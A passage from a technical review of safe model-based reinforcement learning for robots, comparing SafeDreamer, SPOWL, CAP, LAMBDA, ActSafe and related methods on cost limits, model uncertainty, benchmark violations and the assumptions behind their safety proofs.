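In both cases, the planner finds many plans predicted to stay within the cost limit, so it doesn't switch to minimising cost. A disagreement gate would help only if its networks didn't all make the same mistake.

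During training, SafeDreamer adds each collision to its dataset and retrains the world model, so after the robot hits glass, the model can learn to predict the cost of hitting it. If the networks stay fixed during use, as in Huang and colleagues' final tests, the robot can drive into the same glass door again.

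## Whether SafeDreamer and similar planners keep violations low

In simulation, SafeDreamer often brings the average cost per episode close to zero on the task it trained on. An independent rerun on five tasks found higher costs on two and low rewards on most. The clearest published figures come from BSRP-Lag, the version that acts without searching for a plan, so they are weaker evidence for planning under a cost limit than they may seem.

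### Five navigation tasks

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The robots received only images, from one view facing forwards and one facing backwards. There were five tasks of three kinds:

- *Goal*: The robot drives to a series of targets. Entering a marked hazard or touching a fragile vase has a cost. A small robot called Point did an easy and a more crowded version, and a two-wheeled robot called Car did the easy one.
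- *Push*: Point pushes a box to a series of targets.
- *Button*: Point presses whichever button is highlighted and has to avoid moving objects.

Huang and colleagues trained each method for 2 million steps in five separate runs, then stopped updating the networks and averaged the reward and cost over 10 test episodes of 1,000 steps.

BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also combines a world model with a cost limit, but incurred 94.3% less cost. That percentage combines normalised results from all five tasks, so it doesn't give the number of violations. A fall from 50 to 2.85 and one from 10 to 0.57 are both 94.3% reductions, but only the second would meet SafeDreamer's limit of 2. Huang and colleagues report that all three versions of SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost with that limit, though they show the planning versions' results only in plots.

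On the easy Goal task with the Point robot and on Push, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which does not account for violations. Avoiding violations therefore reduced reward little or not at all on these tasks.

Huang and colleagues lowered the limit for LAMBDA and the other constrained methods from the usual 25 to 2. This gave every method the same target, but a method developed for a limit of 25 may not work well at 2. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested PPO-Lagrangian, a method without a world model, at both limits. The lower limit reduced its average cost on two of the same five tasks and increased it on the other three, including from 24.2 to 33.5 on Push. The results varied a lot between runs, but a stricter limit doesn't guarantee fewer violations.

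Another comparison tests the search without a learned model. Huang and colleagues ran the constrained cross-entropy method on the true simulator, and it still struggled to stay safe on Button, where obstacles move, even though its predictions were exact. They attribute this to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic. It also drew only 150 sequences per round, compared with SafeDreamer's 500, so having too few candidates may have contributed.

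### Racing and driving

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag on three racing and driving tasks:

| Task | Agent | Performance | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | Reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | Reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | Reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | Reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with reward shaping | 72% arrived | 14.1 |
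| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 100% arrived | 2.2 |

In FormulaOne, another Safety-Gymnasium task, the robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to reach a goal without hitting barriers or fences. SafeDreamer earned 21% less reward than DreamerV3 and had more than 99% less cost. In Car-Racing, where only skids add to the cost, its reward was less than 2% below DreamerV3's.

These are large improvements, but DreamerV3 is not trained to avoid violations. The comparison shows that the cost signal changes SafeDreamer's behaviour, but it does not show that SafeDreamer is safer than other constrained methods.

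The MetaDrive result is less reassuring than it looks from the arrival rate. A cost of 2.2 means the car hit something or left the road for about two steps per trip. The car also trained and was tested on the same road, with the other vehicles in new random positions each time. With only ten test trips, the true arrival rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

### Averages and single episodes

A low average can hide a few bad episodes. If the FormulaOne figure covers 50 episodes (five runs of ten, as in the navigation tasks), an average of 0.43 means about 21 violating steps in total. The robot might have brushed a barrier once in each of 21 episodes, or stayed pressed against a fence for 21 steps in a single episode. Both cases give the same average but would cause different amounts of damage.

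Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety constraint. The first limits the average cost, as SafeDreamer's does, the second limits the probability of a violation (a chance constraint), and the third applies to every trajectory. Even a very low average cost doesn't guarantee that a robot will never hit a person.

Tests of this size also can't rule out rare accidents. If a robot completes 50 independent episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be almost 6% of episodes. At that rate, a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day might have an accident on several of them.

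### An independent rerun

Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer themselves on the same five tasks and two harder ones, in which the Doggo and Ant robots have to learn to walk as well as avoid hazards. They trained every method for 5 million steps on lists of measurements instead of images. They were testing their own method, SPOWL, against SafeDreamer, so they had less reason to find the best settings for SafeDreamer. They also ran TD-MPC2, which ignores safety violations.

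| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| Point, crowded Goal | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Point, Push | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| Point, Button | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
| Car, Goal | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
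| Doggo, Goal | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| Ant, Goal | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

Latyshev and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's violations as very low, which is true of five tasks but not of Point's easy Goal task or Push, where the average cost was well above 2. The spread on those two tasks was about as large as the average, so some runs were probably much safer than others.

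The rerun's results partly match those of Huang and colleagues, who also tested measurement inputs on the two easy Goal tasks and found that SafeDreamer had a higher reward and a lower cost than the other methods. In the rerun, SafeDreamer had a higher reward and a lower cost on both tasks than PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2. But the rerun doesn't support the claim of nearly zero cost on the easy Goal task with Point. Huang and colleagues had adapted the measurements to make them easier for a model to learn, which may explain some of the difference.

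SafeDreamer's reward on the five easier tasks was between 0% and 60% of TD-MPC2's. Part of this gap comes from DreamerV3, the algorithm SafeDreamer builds on. Latyshev and colleagues note that agents of that family have trouble with large continuous control problems even without safety constraints. SPOWL has an advantage because it builds on TD-MPC2. Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 on the same measurements would better isolate the effect of the safety constraints.

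The zeros for Doggo and Ant are not evidence of safety, because SafeDreamer failed to learn either task, and a robot that can't walk into a hazard records no violations. On Ant it could not start collecting data properly, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and Ant episodes can end sooner.

SPOWL also exceeded a cost limit of 2 on some tasks. Its cost was 4.8 on the crowded Goal task and 5.4 on Button, where SafeDreamer's was almost zero.

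### Violations during training

An agent whose final cost is zero may still have been very unsafe during training. On the crowded Goal task, SafeDreamer's cost over all of training averaged 0.0221 per step, or 22 per episode of 1,000 steps, which is eleven times the limit of 2. Over 5 million steps, that adds up to roughly 110,000 steps' worth of violations. SafeDreamer still learned much more safely than TD-MPC2, an agent with no constraint, whose training cost was more than seven times higher.

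On Push, SafeDreamer's cost was about 7 per 1,000 steps both over all of training and at the end, so the extra training apparently had not made it safer.

Huang and colleagues write that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the beginning of training. The rerun suggests this is true only relative to other methods. Some early violations are hard to avoid because the cost model learns to recognize collisions from examples, which can be collected harmlessly only with a simulated robot.

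### Low cost from standing still

A robot in Safety-Gymnasium starts each episode in a safe place, and Huang and colleagues point out that it could keep its cost at zero by staying there. A low cost therefore means little unless the robot also completes its task. In the rerun, SafeDreamer got a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.3 on Button, about what a robot that hardly moves would get.

Wang and colleagues warn that a planner's apparent safety may come from "a hidden reliance on frequent safe stops" rather than a better estimate of risk. To tell these apart, they recommend reporting how far ahead the planner predicts, how often it replans, how long each decision takes, how much safety margin remains when the robot acts, and what happens when no plan satisfies the constraint. They also want training cost, violations during use and reward reported separately.

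Huang and colleagues report reward and cost separately, which is enough to address the warning for some tasks. SafeDreamer kept 98% of DreamerV3's reward in Car-Racing and matched it in Push with camera images, so it was clearly still doing both tasks. But they don't report how often the planning versions found too few safe plans and switched to minimising cost. If that happened on most steps, the low cost would come mainly from this emergency rule.

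Their ranking of methods also favours caution, because any agent that breaks the limit ranks below any agent that meets it, whatever their rewards. A robot that never moved would therefore rank above SPOWL on Button, provided that the moving obstacles missed it. This rule makes sense for a machine that could injure someone, but it is less useful for choosing between two warehouse robots if the safer one makes no deliveries.

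### How SPOWL switches between a planner and a policy

Latyshev and colleagues trace part of the loss in reward to fixed cost limits. They tested several limits by running the constrained cross-entropy method on SPOWL's world model.

When the test used an estimate of long-term cost, low limits stopped the robot from learning at first. Its early behaviour was unsafe, so the estimated cost was high and almost no plan passed. The reward began to rise only after the estimates fell below the limit. Higher limits let the robot explore, but violations rose steeply as a result.

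Latyshev and colleagues also tried counting only the cost predicted within each plan, as SafeDreamer's OSRP version does. The reward then rose faster, but the planner could detect a hazard too late. SPOWL's plans are only three steps long, so they calculate that a cost limit of 1 per plan could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Limits strict enough to prevent this greatly reduced the reward. SafeDreamer's limit over 15 steps is also very strict, which may help explain its low rewards in the rerun.

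SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. It trains a policy with a price on cost, much as BSRP-Lag does, and then uses that policy as the standard for its planner:

1. The policy proposes several plans, and the world model predicts their returns and costs, including a critic's estimate of what comes after the third step.
2. The average return and average cost of these plans become the thresholds.
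3. The planner samples more plans and keeps those with at least the average return and at most the average cost. If there are none, it uses the policy's plans.
4. After several rounds, the critics compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's own action. The robot takes the planned action only if its estimated long-term reward is at least as high and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.

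Suppose the policy's plans have an average return of 8 and an average cost of 0.6. A plan with a return of 12 and a cost of 0.9 fails, but one with a return of 9 and a cost of 0.4 passes. If the critics then estimate a long-term cost of 1.1 for the planned action and 1.0 for the policy's action, the robot follows the policy.

In the experiments, the planner chose more than 60% of all actions, and combining it with the policy generally worked better than using either alone. The planner helped most in pushing the box, because looking ahead kept the robot from leaving the box in a bad place. On Doggo, the policy learned much faster than the planner.

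The switch protects the robot from some of the planner's mistakes, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on each plan's cost. If the policy's plans have an average cost of 5, a plan with a cost of 4.9 passes. The policy's training is supposed to prevent this by holding its estimated cost to 0.1, which works only if the estimate is accurate. Like SafeDreamer's cost model, the critics that choose between the two actions are learned networks, so they can also miss an unfamiliar hazard such as the glass door.

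SPOWL averages the estimates of five cost critics when it sets their training targets. When Latyshev and colleagues used the lowest estimate instead, the critics underestimated cost and the robot committed dangerous violations. Using the highest led to overestimates and worse solutions.

*Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (2026) keeps the separate safety filter, which discards imagined actions that look unsafe, but ranks the remaining actions differently. It uses a score learned from pairs of long-term outcomes, under the rule that more reward is better and more cost is worse. This score replaces a fixed weighting of reward against cost, such as a Lagrange multiplier. The paper reports strong returns and substantially fewer violations on robot-control and driving benchmarks, though the filter still depends on predicted costs.

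### How much depends on the world model

Huang and colleagues' ablations suggest that SafeDreamer's low costs depend heavily on how well the latent state represents the scene. Without image reconstruction, the cost did not fall on the easy Goal task, and a larger latent state reduced the cost more on the crowded version.

Latyshev and colleagues got a different result with SPOWL, whose world model doesn't reconstruct its inputs. When they added a decoder that did, safety didn't improve and the reward fell considerably.

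Differences in the agents' inputs could explain why the two results differ. A small hazard may take up only a few of the thousands of pixels in a camera image, and reconstruction trains the encoder to preserve it. SPOWL's measurements already include distances to nearby objects, so its encoder is less likely to lose information about hazards. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two agents differ in many other ways. Still, a change that made SafeDreamer safer may not do the same for another model.

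### Learning from recordings and on a real arm

A robot can avoid much of the danger of early training by learning from recordings first. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeDreamer in this way, with an agent that trains on a fixed dataset and then continues learning as it acts. Like BSRP-Lag, the agent uses imagined rollouts to train a policy and doesn't search for a plan at each step.

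FOSP also changes how the agent weighs reward against cost. For each state, it estimates u, the probability that the policy will run into a violation from there. Leaving aside the terms that keep the policy close to the recordings, training aims to maximise

V_R × (1 − u) − V_C × u,

where V_R is the expected future reward and V_C the expected future cost. Suppose V_R is 10 and V_C is 5. If u is 0.1, the result is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, and reward dominates. If u is 0.9, the result is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the policy gains most by reducing cost. A Lagrange multiplier charges the same price for cost in every state, while this objective puts safety first where a violation is likely. A separate constraint requires the expected cost to be zero in safe states.

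The method takes care not to lose what the policy learned from the recordings. It freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and the agent picks one at random with probabilities that depend on their estimated values:

P(action k) = exp(Q_k / α) / [exp(Q_old / α) + exp(Q_new / α)].

With α = 1 and values of 2 for the old action and 1 for the new one, the agent takes the old action 73% of the time. It tries the new action the other 27% of the time, so a wrong estimate can put the robot at risk.

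Cao and colleagues compared FOSP with SafeDreamer and other methods on simulated tasks, with 1 million steps of training on recordings followed by 500,000 steps of further learning. They report that FOSP had almost no safety violations in either phase and performed better than earlier methods.

Cao and colleagues also used FOSP on a real Franka robot arm that had to plan its movements around unsafe regions. The arm learned from real data, not a simulator, and after a few trials it adapted to new unsafe regions. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone that an agent with a world model and a cost signal can work on hardware. But the arm had practised with the new regions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens the first time a robot meets one. Cao and colleagues developed FOSP because a policy trained only on recordings can seriously violate its constraints in unfamiliar environments.

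### Tests under changed conditions

SafeDreamer's tests include some variety, but only of the kinds the agent trained on. Car-Racing generates a new track for every episode, so the low cost there doesn't come from memorising one circuit. FormulaOne varies the starting point, and MetaDrive varies the positions of the other cars. Huang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task. After training, they didn't change the robot's dynamics, add an unfamiliar kind of obstacle or make the camera noisier.

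*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a driving policy in heavier traffic, which is closer to what a deployed car would face. It trains the policy from recordings, using a world model and a penalty on cost. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, also scores the safety of each recorded scene from 0 to 1. The world model learns to predict these scores, and a low score reduces how strongly the policy is trained to seek reward. The paper gives the example of a stopped school bus with children crossing the road. An ordinary cost signal may stay at zero until the car hits someone, but a vision-language model can recognise the danger in advance.

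In simulation, VLM-SAFE was more robust than the baselines to changes in traffic density. This supports adding a richer measure of danger, but denser traffic is a fairly mild change for a world model because each car still looks familiar and the road surface is the same. The test therefore doesn't cover errors in predicted motion, like those on the icy floor.

Wang and colleagues say that SafeDreamer's results come from simulation and that it is an open question whether they transfer to other settings. They also stress that its safety claims hold only if the learned costs are right, the latent state is accurate and the benchmark's violations correspond to real hazards. For example, a cost that counts only collisions would not penalize a robot for squeezing an object too hard or spilling a liquid.

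Safe Deep Policy Adaptation, a 2024 method, places a filter between a learned controller and the motors to change commands that would take the system out of a safe set of states. It was tested on a small remote-controlled car with disturbances that were absent from training. The test is relevant to changed dynamics, but its results can't be credited to SafeDreamer because the filter doesn't use SafeDreamer's cost-limited search.

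For planners, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the outcomes of the same plans in the learned model and in an independent simulator, which would show how often dangerous plans pass as safe in the model. Suppose SafeDreamer considers 500 plans on a floor that has become slippery since training, and 300 pass its cost test. If 30 of those cause a collision in the simulator, 10% of the plans that passed were wrongly accepted. The robot's own collision rate could differ because the search favours plans with high predicted rewards, so a careful test would also record the plan the robot chooses. Huang and colleagues have released more than 80 trained models with their code, so other researchers could run such a test without retraining SafeDreamer.

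## Planners that combine a cost limit with model uncertainty

A cost limit blocks plans that the model predicts will cause too much harm, while an uncertainty gate blocks plans when the model is too uncertain about the outcome, regardless of the predicted harm. Each can therefore allow a dangerous plan that the other would block. Several methods combine them, usually by raising a plan's predicted cost when the model is uncertain. In simulation this has reduced violations, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't help when every network in the ensemble fails to predict a hazard.

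### What each safeguard misses

Consider four plans for the warehouse robot:

| Plan | Predicted cost | Disagreement | Cost limit | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over a shelf on the fastest route | High | Low | Blocks | Passes |
| Cross a wet patch | Low on average | High | Passes | Blocks |
| Drive past blowing scraps of paper | Low | High | Passes | Blocks |
| Drive through a closed glass door | Low | Low | Passes | Passes |

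A designer could run both tests and reject any plan that fails either one. That would stop the robot from hitting the shelf and from crossing the wet patch, but it would still raise the false alarm about the paper, whose path is uncertain but harmless. Judging a plan by the highest cost any network predicts avoids this false alarm, because that cost is zero if no network predicts that the paper will cause a violation.

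Neither approach detects the glass door. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot's internal state no longer includes an obstacle hidden behind something else. The model may then predict a clear path, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop. If all the networks start from that same internal state, they may all predict a clear path.

### Five predictions and one limit

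Suppose five networks predict costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for a plan, and the limit is 0.5. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The table compares four rules on this plan and on another for which all five networks predict 0.

| Rule | Costs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Costs 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2, passes | 0, passes |
| Maximum | 1, fails | 0, passes |
| Average + 0.5 × standard deviation | 0.4, passes | 0, passes |
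| Average + 1 × standard deviation | 0.6, fails | 0, passes |

When only one of the five networks predicts a high cost, the plan passes if the planner uses the average prediction but is rejected if it uses the maximum. Adding a penalty on the spread of the predictions rejects the plan only if the penalty's weight is above 0.75. When all five networks predict 0, the maximum and the spread are both 0, so the plan passes under either method, whatever the weight.

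Adding networks to an ensemble helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of five networks independently has a 30% chance of recognising a hazard, at least one will recognise it 83% of the time. But if the training data contains no glass, a hundred networks may all miss a glass door. A planner that uses the ensemble's maximum predicted cost also rejects more safe plans as the ensemble grows. If each network independently predicts a collision for 2% of safe plans, the planner rejects about 10% of safe plans with five networks and 33% with twenty.

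### Taking the worst prediction

The *robust cross-entropy method*, the search that Liu and colleagues developed before SafeDreamer, applies the maximum at every step. It runs each sequence of eight actions through four or five networks and computes

cost of plan = Σ βᵗ × (highest cost that any network predicts at step t),

where t runs from 0 to 7, each cost is 0 or 1, and β is 0.4. Suppose one network predicts a single collision at the third step and another predicts one at the sixth. Both collisions count, although no network predicts more than one. The rule is therefore at least as strict as taking the worst total from any single network.

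A plan passes only if no network predicts a violation. If none of the 500 plans in a round passes, the search keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. Like SafeDreamer, it has no rule for halting. The factor β then makes the search strongly favor plans that postpone a collision, because a collision at the first step counts as 1 and one at the eighth as 0.0016. Postponing the collision may give the planner time to find a way to avoid it.

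The networks in this ensemble predict only the robot's motion, and one separate classifier checks whether each predicted state breaks a rule. The method therefore accounts for uncertainty about where the robot will go, but not about whether a state breaks a rule. If the classifier doesn't recognise glass, the highest cost is zero however much the networks' predictions of the robot's position differ.

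LAMBDA, one of the agents that Huang and colleagues compared with SafeDreamer, uses the worst prediction to train a policy. To avoid the computation needed to train several large world models, it records the weights of one model at intervals during training, fits a bell curve to them and draws five sets of weights from that curve (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*). This approximates a *posterior*, the range of models that remain plausible given the data.

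Each of the five models then simulates 15 steps of the same policy from the same starting state, and critics estimate the reward and cost after that. Training uses the highest of the five reward estimates, to encourage the agent to try new behaviour, and the highest of the five cost estimates, to restrain it. The two may come from different models. Suppose the rewards are 8, 9, 10, 9 and 12, the costs are 5, 8, 6, 30 and 20, and the limit is 25. The policy is trained as if its reward were 12 and its cost 30. That cost is over the limit, so the policy has to become safer, even though the average cost is only 13.8.

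All five sets of weights come from a single training run, so they may share more errors than separately trained networks would. To spread the sets out, As and colleagues vary the learning rate in cycles. Like MOPO's, the finished policy acts without an uncertainty check.

### Adding a penalty and adjusting it

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) presents CAP, a method that keeps the planner running. CAP searches with the constrained cross-entropy method and adds κ × u to the predicted cost of each step, where u is the uncertainty and κ is the weight on it. Unlike the maximum, this penalty also raises the predicted cost when the uncertainty is harmless, such as uncertainty about the path of the blowing paper.

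If κ is too low, the agent can violate the cost limit, and if it is too high, the agent can't learn its task. CAP therefore adjusts κ after each episode based on the episode's real cost, using the same update as for a Lagrange multiplier. κ sets how much uncertainty adds to the predicted cost, while the multiplier sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid cost. Raising κ after a collision with the glass door helps no more than raising the multiplier would, because the networks' disagreement about the door is close to zero until they retrain.

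The rule also makes the agent less cautious after a run of safe episodes, until its real cost approaches the limit. This is sensible when the limit is an acceptable amount of wear on a motor, but less so when each violation could injure someone. If the limit is zero, the real cost can never fall below it, so κ never decreases.

### Avoiding uncertainty or exploring it

Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues' method, penalizes excessive uncertainty as heavily as a crash. It trains a safety filter in the learned model, with a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If the system crashes or a step's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the rollout ends with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99. UNISafe also counts uncertain transitions as failures, but Dyna-SAuR keeps collecting data and retraining the model, so the filter can permit more over time.

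The task policy proposes an action, and the filter sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If the proposed action is forbidden, the robot executes the nearest permitted one. For example, if steering ranges from −1 to 1 and the filter permits only values of 0.2 or higher, a proposal of −0.5 becomes 0.2. An extra term in training discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

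Dyna-SAuR also uses Infoprop's limit on the uncertainty that builds up along a rollout. Exceeding that limit ends the rollout but doesn't count as a failure, because otherwise the filter could be penalised for keeping the robot safe for a long time.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead sends the agent towards uncertainty. It calculates the highest expected cost of a policy under any model that is still plausible. Among the policies whose highest cost is within the limit, it first runs the one that visits the most uncertain situations. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward while keeping the highest cost within the same limit.

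Suppose the cost limit is 10. The model estimates that one policy costs between 2 and 6, and that a second policy with a higher reward costs between 4 and 14. Only the first is allowed, because the second might exceed the limit. Running the first policy in unfamiliar situations where it stays within the limit improves the model, which might narrow the second policy's estimated cost to between 6 and 9. The robot can then use the second policy, without having had to try it while it might have exceeded the limit.

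A gate that rejects uncertain plans could prevent the robot from collecting this data. In a related objection to safety filters, As and colleagues argue that a filter can keep a robot safe while the robot explores very badly.

### What changes without the uncertainty term

CAP offers the clearest comparison, because Ma and colleagues ran the same planner with several fixed values of κ, including zero. In HalfCheetah, the cost was the robot's speed, the limit was 152, and training lasted 100 episodes. In Car-Racing, the cost was the number of steps with a skidding wheel, the limit was zero, and training lasted 200 episodes.

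| Weight κ | HalfCheetah return | Final cost | Episodes over limit | Car-Racing return | Final cost | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

Compared with κ = 0, the adjusted penalty almost eliminated violations on HalfCheetah and halved the number of violating episodes on Car-Racing. It reduced the return by 8% on HalfCheetah and 19% on Car-Racing. A fixed weight of 1 led to fewer violations on both tasks, but also to much lower returns.

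This is good evidence that adding an allowance to the predicted cost can prevent violations, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimate, u, is informative. If u were the same for every plan, the update would still raise the allowance until the real cost met the limit. Ma and colleagues didn't compare CAP with an allowance that was the same for every plan. On HalfCheetah, their u was the largest predicted variance, which measures noise rather than disagreement.

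ActSafe's tests on two small systems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, better isolate the effect of model uncertainty. The full method, which uses a Gaussian process, never violated the constraint in ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that planned with the average prediction did. However, the full method ended with a lower reward than that version.

For LAMBDA, As and colleagues replaced the highest estimates of reward and cost with a rollout averaged over five sampled models. The averaged version was generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn the Button task. But this change removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

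Liu and colleagues didn't test a version of their planner without uncertainty. The two other planners they tested used the same ensemble and differed from theirs only in how they searched and in subtracting a large penalty from the reward instead of discarding unsafe plans. Eisele and colleagues' main ablations changed the filter's design and training data but kept the uncertainty limit. The low violation counts for these two methods therefore can't be credited to their use of uncertainty.

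### Violations while the agent learns

Liu and colleagues counted violations during the first 10,000 steps of training in Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium:

| Task | Robust cross-entropy method | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, crowded Goal | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, Goal | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, crowded Goal | 96 | 578 | 509 |

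The paper attributes the advantage to how the search handles unsafe plans. If only 4 plans in a round are safe and the search keeps 12, a planner with a penalty centres its next round on the 4 safe plans and 8 unsafe ones, while the robust method uses only the 4 safe ones. The robust method's reward was slightly lower than the other planners', and 231 violations in 10,000 steps, or about 23 per 1,000, would still be far too many for a robot working near people.

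By the end of training, LAMBDA met its cost limit of 25 per episode on all six tasks, with costs between 9.1 and 23.1. During training, its cost was 17 to 46 per 1,000 steps, above 25 on every task except Push. On Push, the robot earned almost no reward because the box blocked its view of the goal. It learned the task once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. On most of the other tasks, LAMBDA earned about as much reward as a version trained without a cost limit.

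Part of LAMBDA's success comes from its critics. When As and colleagues kept the same world model but replaced LAMBDA's policy with a short-horizon planner based on Liu and colleagues' method, performance was considerably worse. They suggest that the planner couldn't find a goal outside the camera's view, whereas LAMBDA's policy had learned to turn until the goal appeared.

For camera images, ActSafe replaces Gaussian processes, which handle such large inputs poorly, with an ensemble of world models. It approximates the worst case with MOPO's approach to uncertainty. The agent first collects data during a 200,000-step warm-up in which safety doesn't count. Afterwards, it had significantly fewer violations than LAMBDA or BSRP-Lag (SafeDreamer's version without a search), but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The warm-up is realistic only where someone can supervise the robot or make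 its mistakes harmless.

In the same comparison, BSRP-Lag generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results. Each group tested its own method against the other's, and the settings differed, so neither ranking is certain.

Dyna-SAuR reports the fewest failures, though on different tasks. In one, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal near the edge of its permitted range, and each of ten training runs had at most one failure. On this task and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, a version of Infoprop without a safety mechanism, and DH-RL, an earlier method that learns a filter by direct trial. That version of Infoprop earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

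Like ActSafe, Dyna-SAuR starts with some initial data, and its failure count excludes any failures that occurred while collecting it. On Walker, its performance stopped improving as training continued. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the certain region grows too slowly when the state has many components, which is a drawback of treating every uncertain step as a failure.

### What the proofs assume

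CAP and ActSafe have proofs that the agent stays within its limit throughout training, but neither proof covers the versions that use neural networks.

CAP's theorem applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions. If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, a policy's real cost can't exceed its predicted cost plus a suitably weighted sum of u. For S states, A actions and n recorded visits to a given combination, Ma and colleagues show that

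u = √[ S / (8n) × ln(4SA / δ) ]

is large enough with probability 1 − δ. Replacing 4SA with 4KSA extends this to all the policies in K training episodes.

Ma and colleagues tested the finite case on an 8 × 8 grid with four possible moves, so S is 64 and A is 4. With δ = 5% and 100 visits to every combination of position and move, u is 0.89 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The agent collected only 15,000 transitions, an average of 59 per combination, which gives a u of 1.16. They acknowledge that the formula is so conservative that there may be no policy that satisfies the limit.

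In practice, the paper therefore uses a smaller penalty, κ/√n, which the theorem doesn't cover. On 100 random grids, this version had no violations and kept almost all of the reward, while the version with no penalty broke the limit in about 10 of 30 rounds. According to the appendix, the first policy may break the limit, so the count of zero violations may exclude it.

ActSafe's theorem covers continuous states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, provided that:

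- the designer knows a smoothness limit for the environment's dynamics;
- the designer also knows the cost function, and it has no sudden jumps;
- the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step;
- the agent starts with at least one policy that is already safe.

The theorem also shows that ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely, within a finite number of episodes. That number may be very large, because one factor in its formula is the sixth power of the episode length. Doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64. The safety guarantee, like SafeDreamer's limit, covers only the average cost.

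As and colleagues assume that the true environment is among the models LAMBDA's posterior can produce, but they don't prove that this makes the agent safe. Liu and colleagues offer no safety theorem. Eisele and colleagues prove a narrower result, which converts the filter's expected total reward into a minimum expected time before failure. With γ = 0.99, an expected total of 90 out of a possible 100 means an average of at least 298 steps before failure. But the filter learns its estimate of that total from the model, so the figure applies to a real robot only if both the estimate and the model are accurate.

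The theorems for CAP and ActSafe, like MOReL's, assume that the environment stays the same. CAP's penalty shrinks with every visit to a state, so if a robot has often crossed a floor when it was dry, the penalty there stays small even after someone spills water on it.
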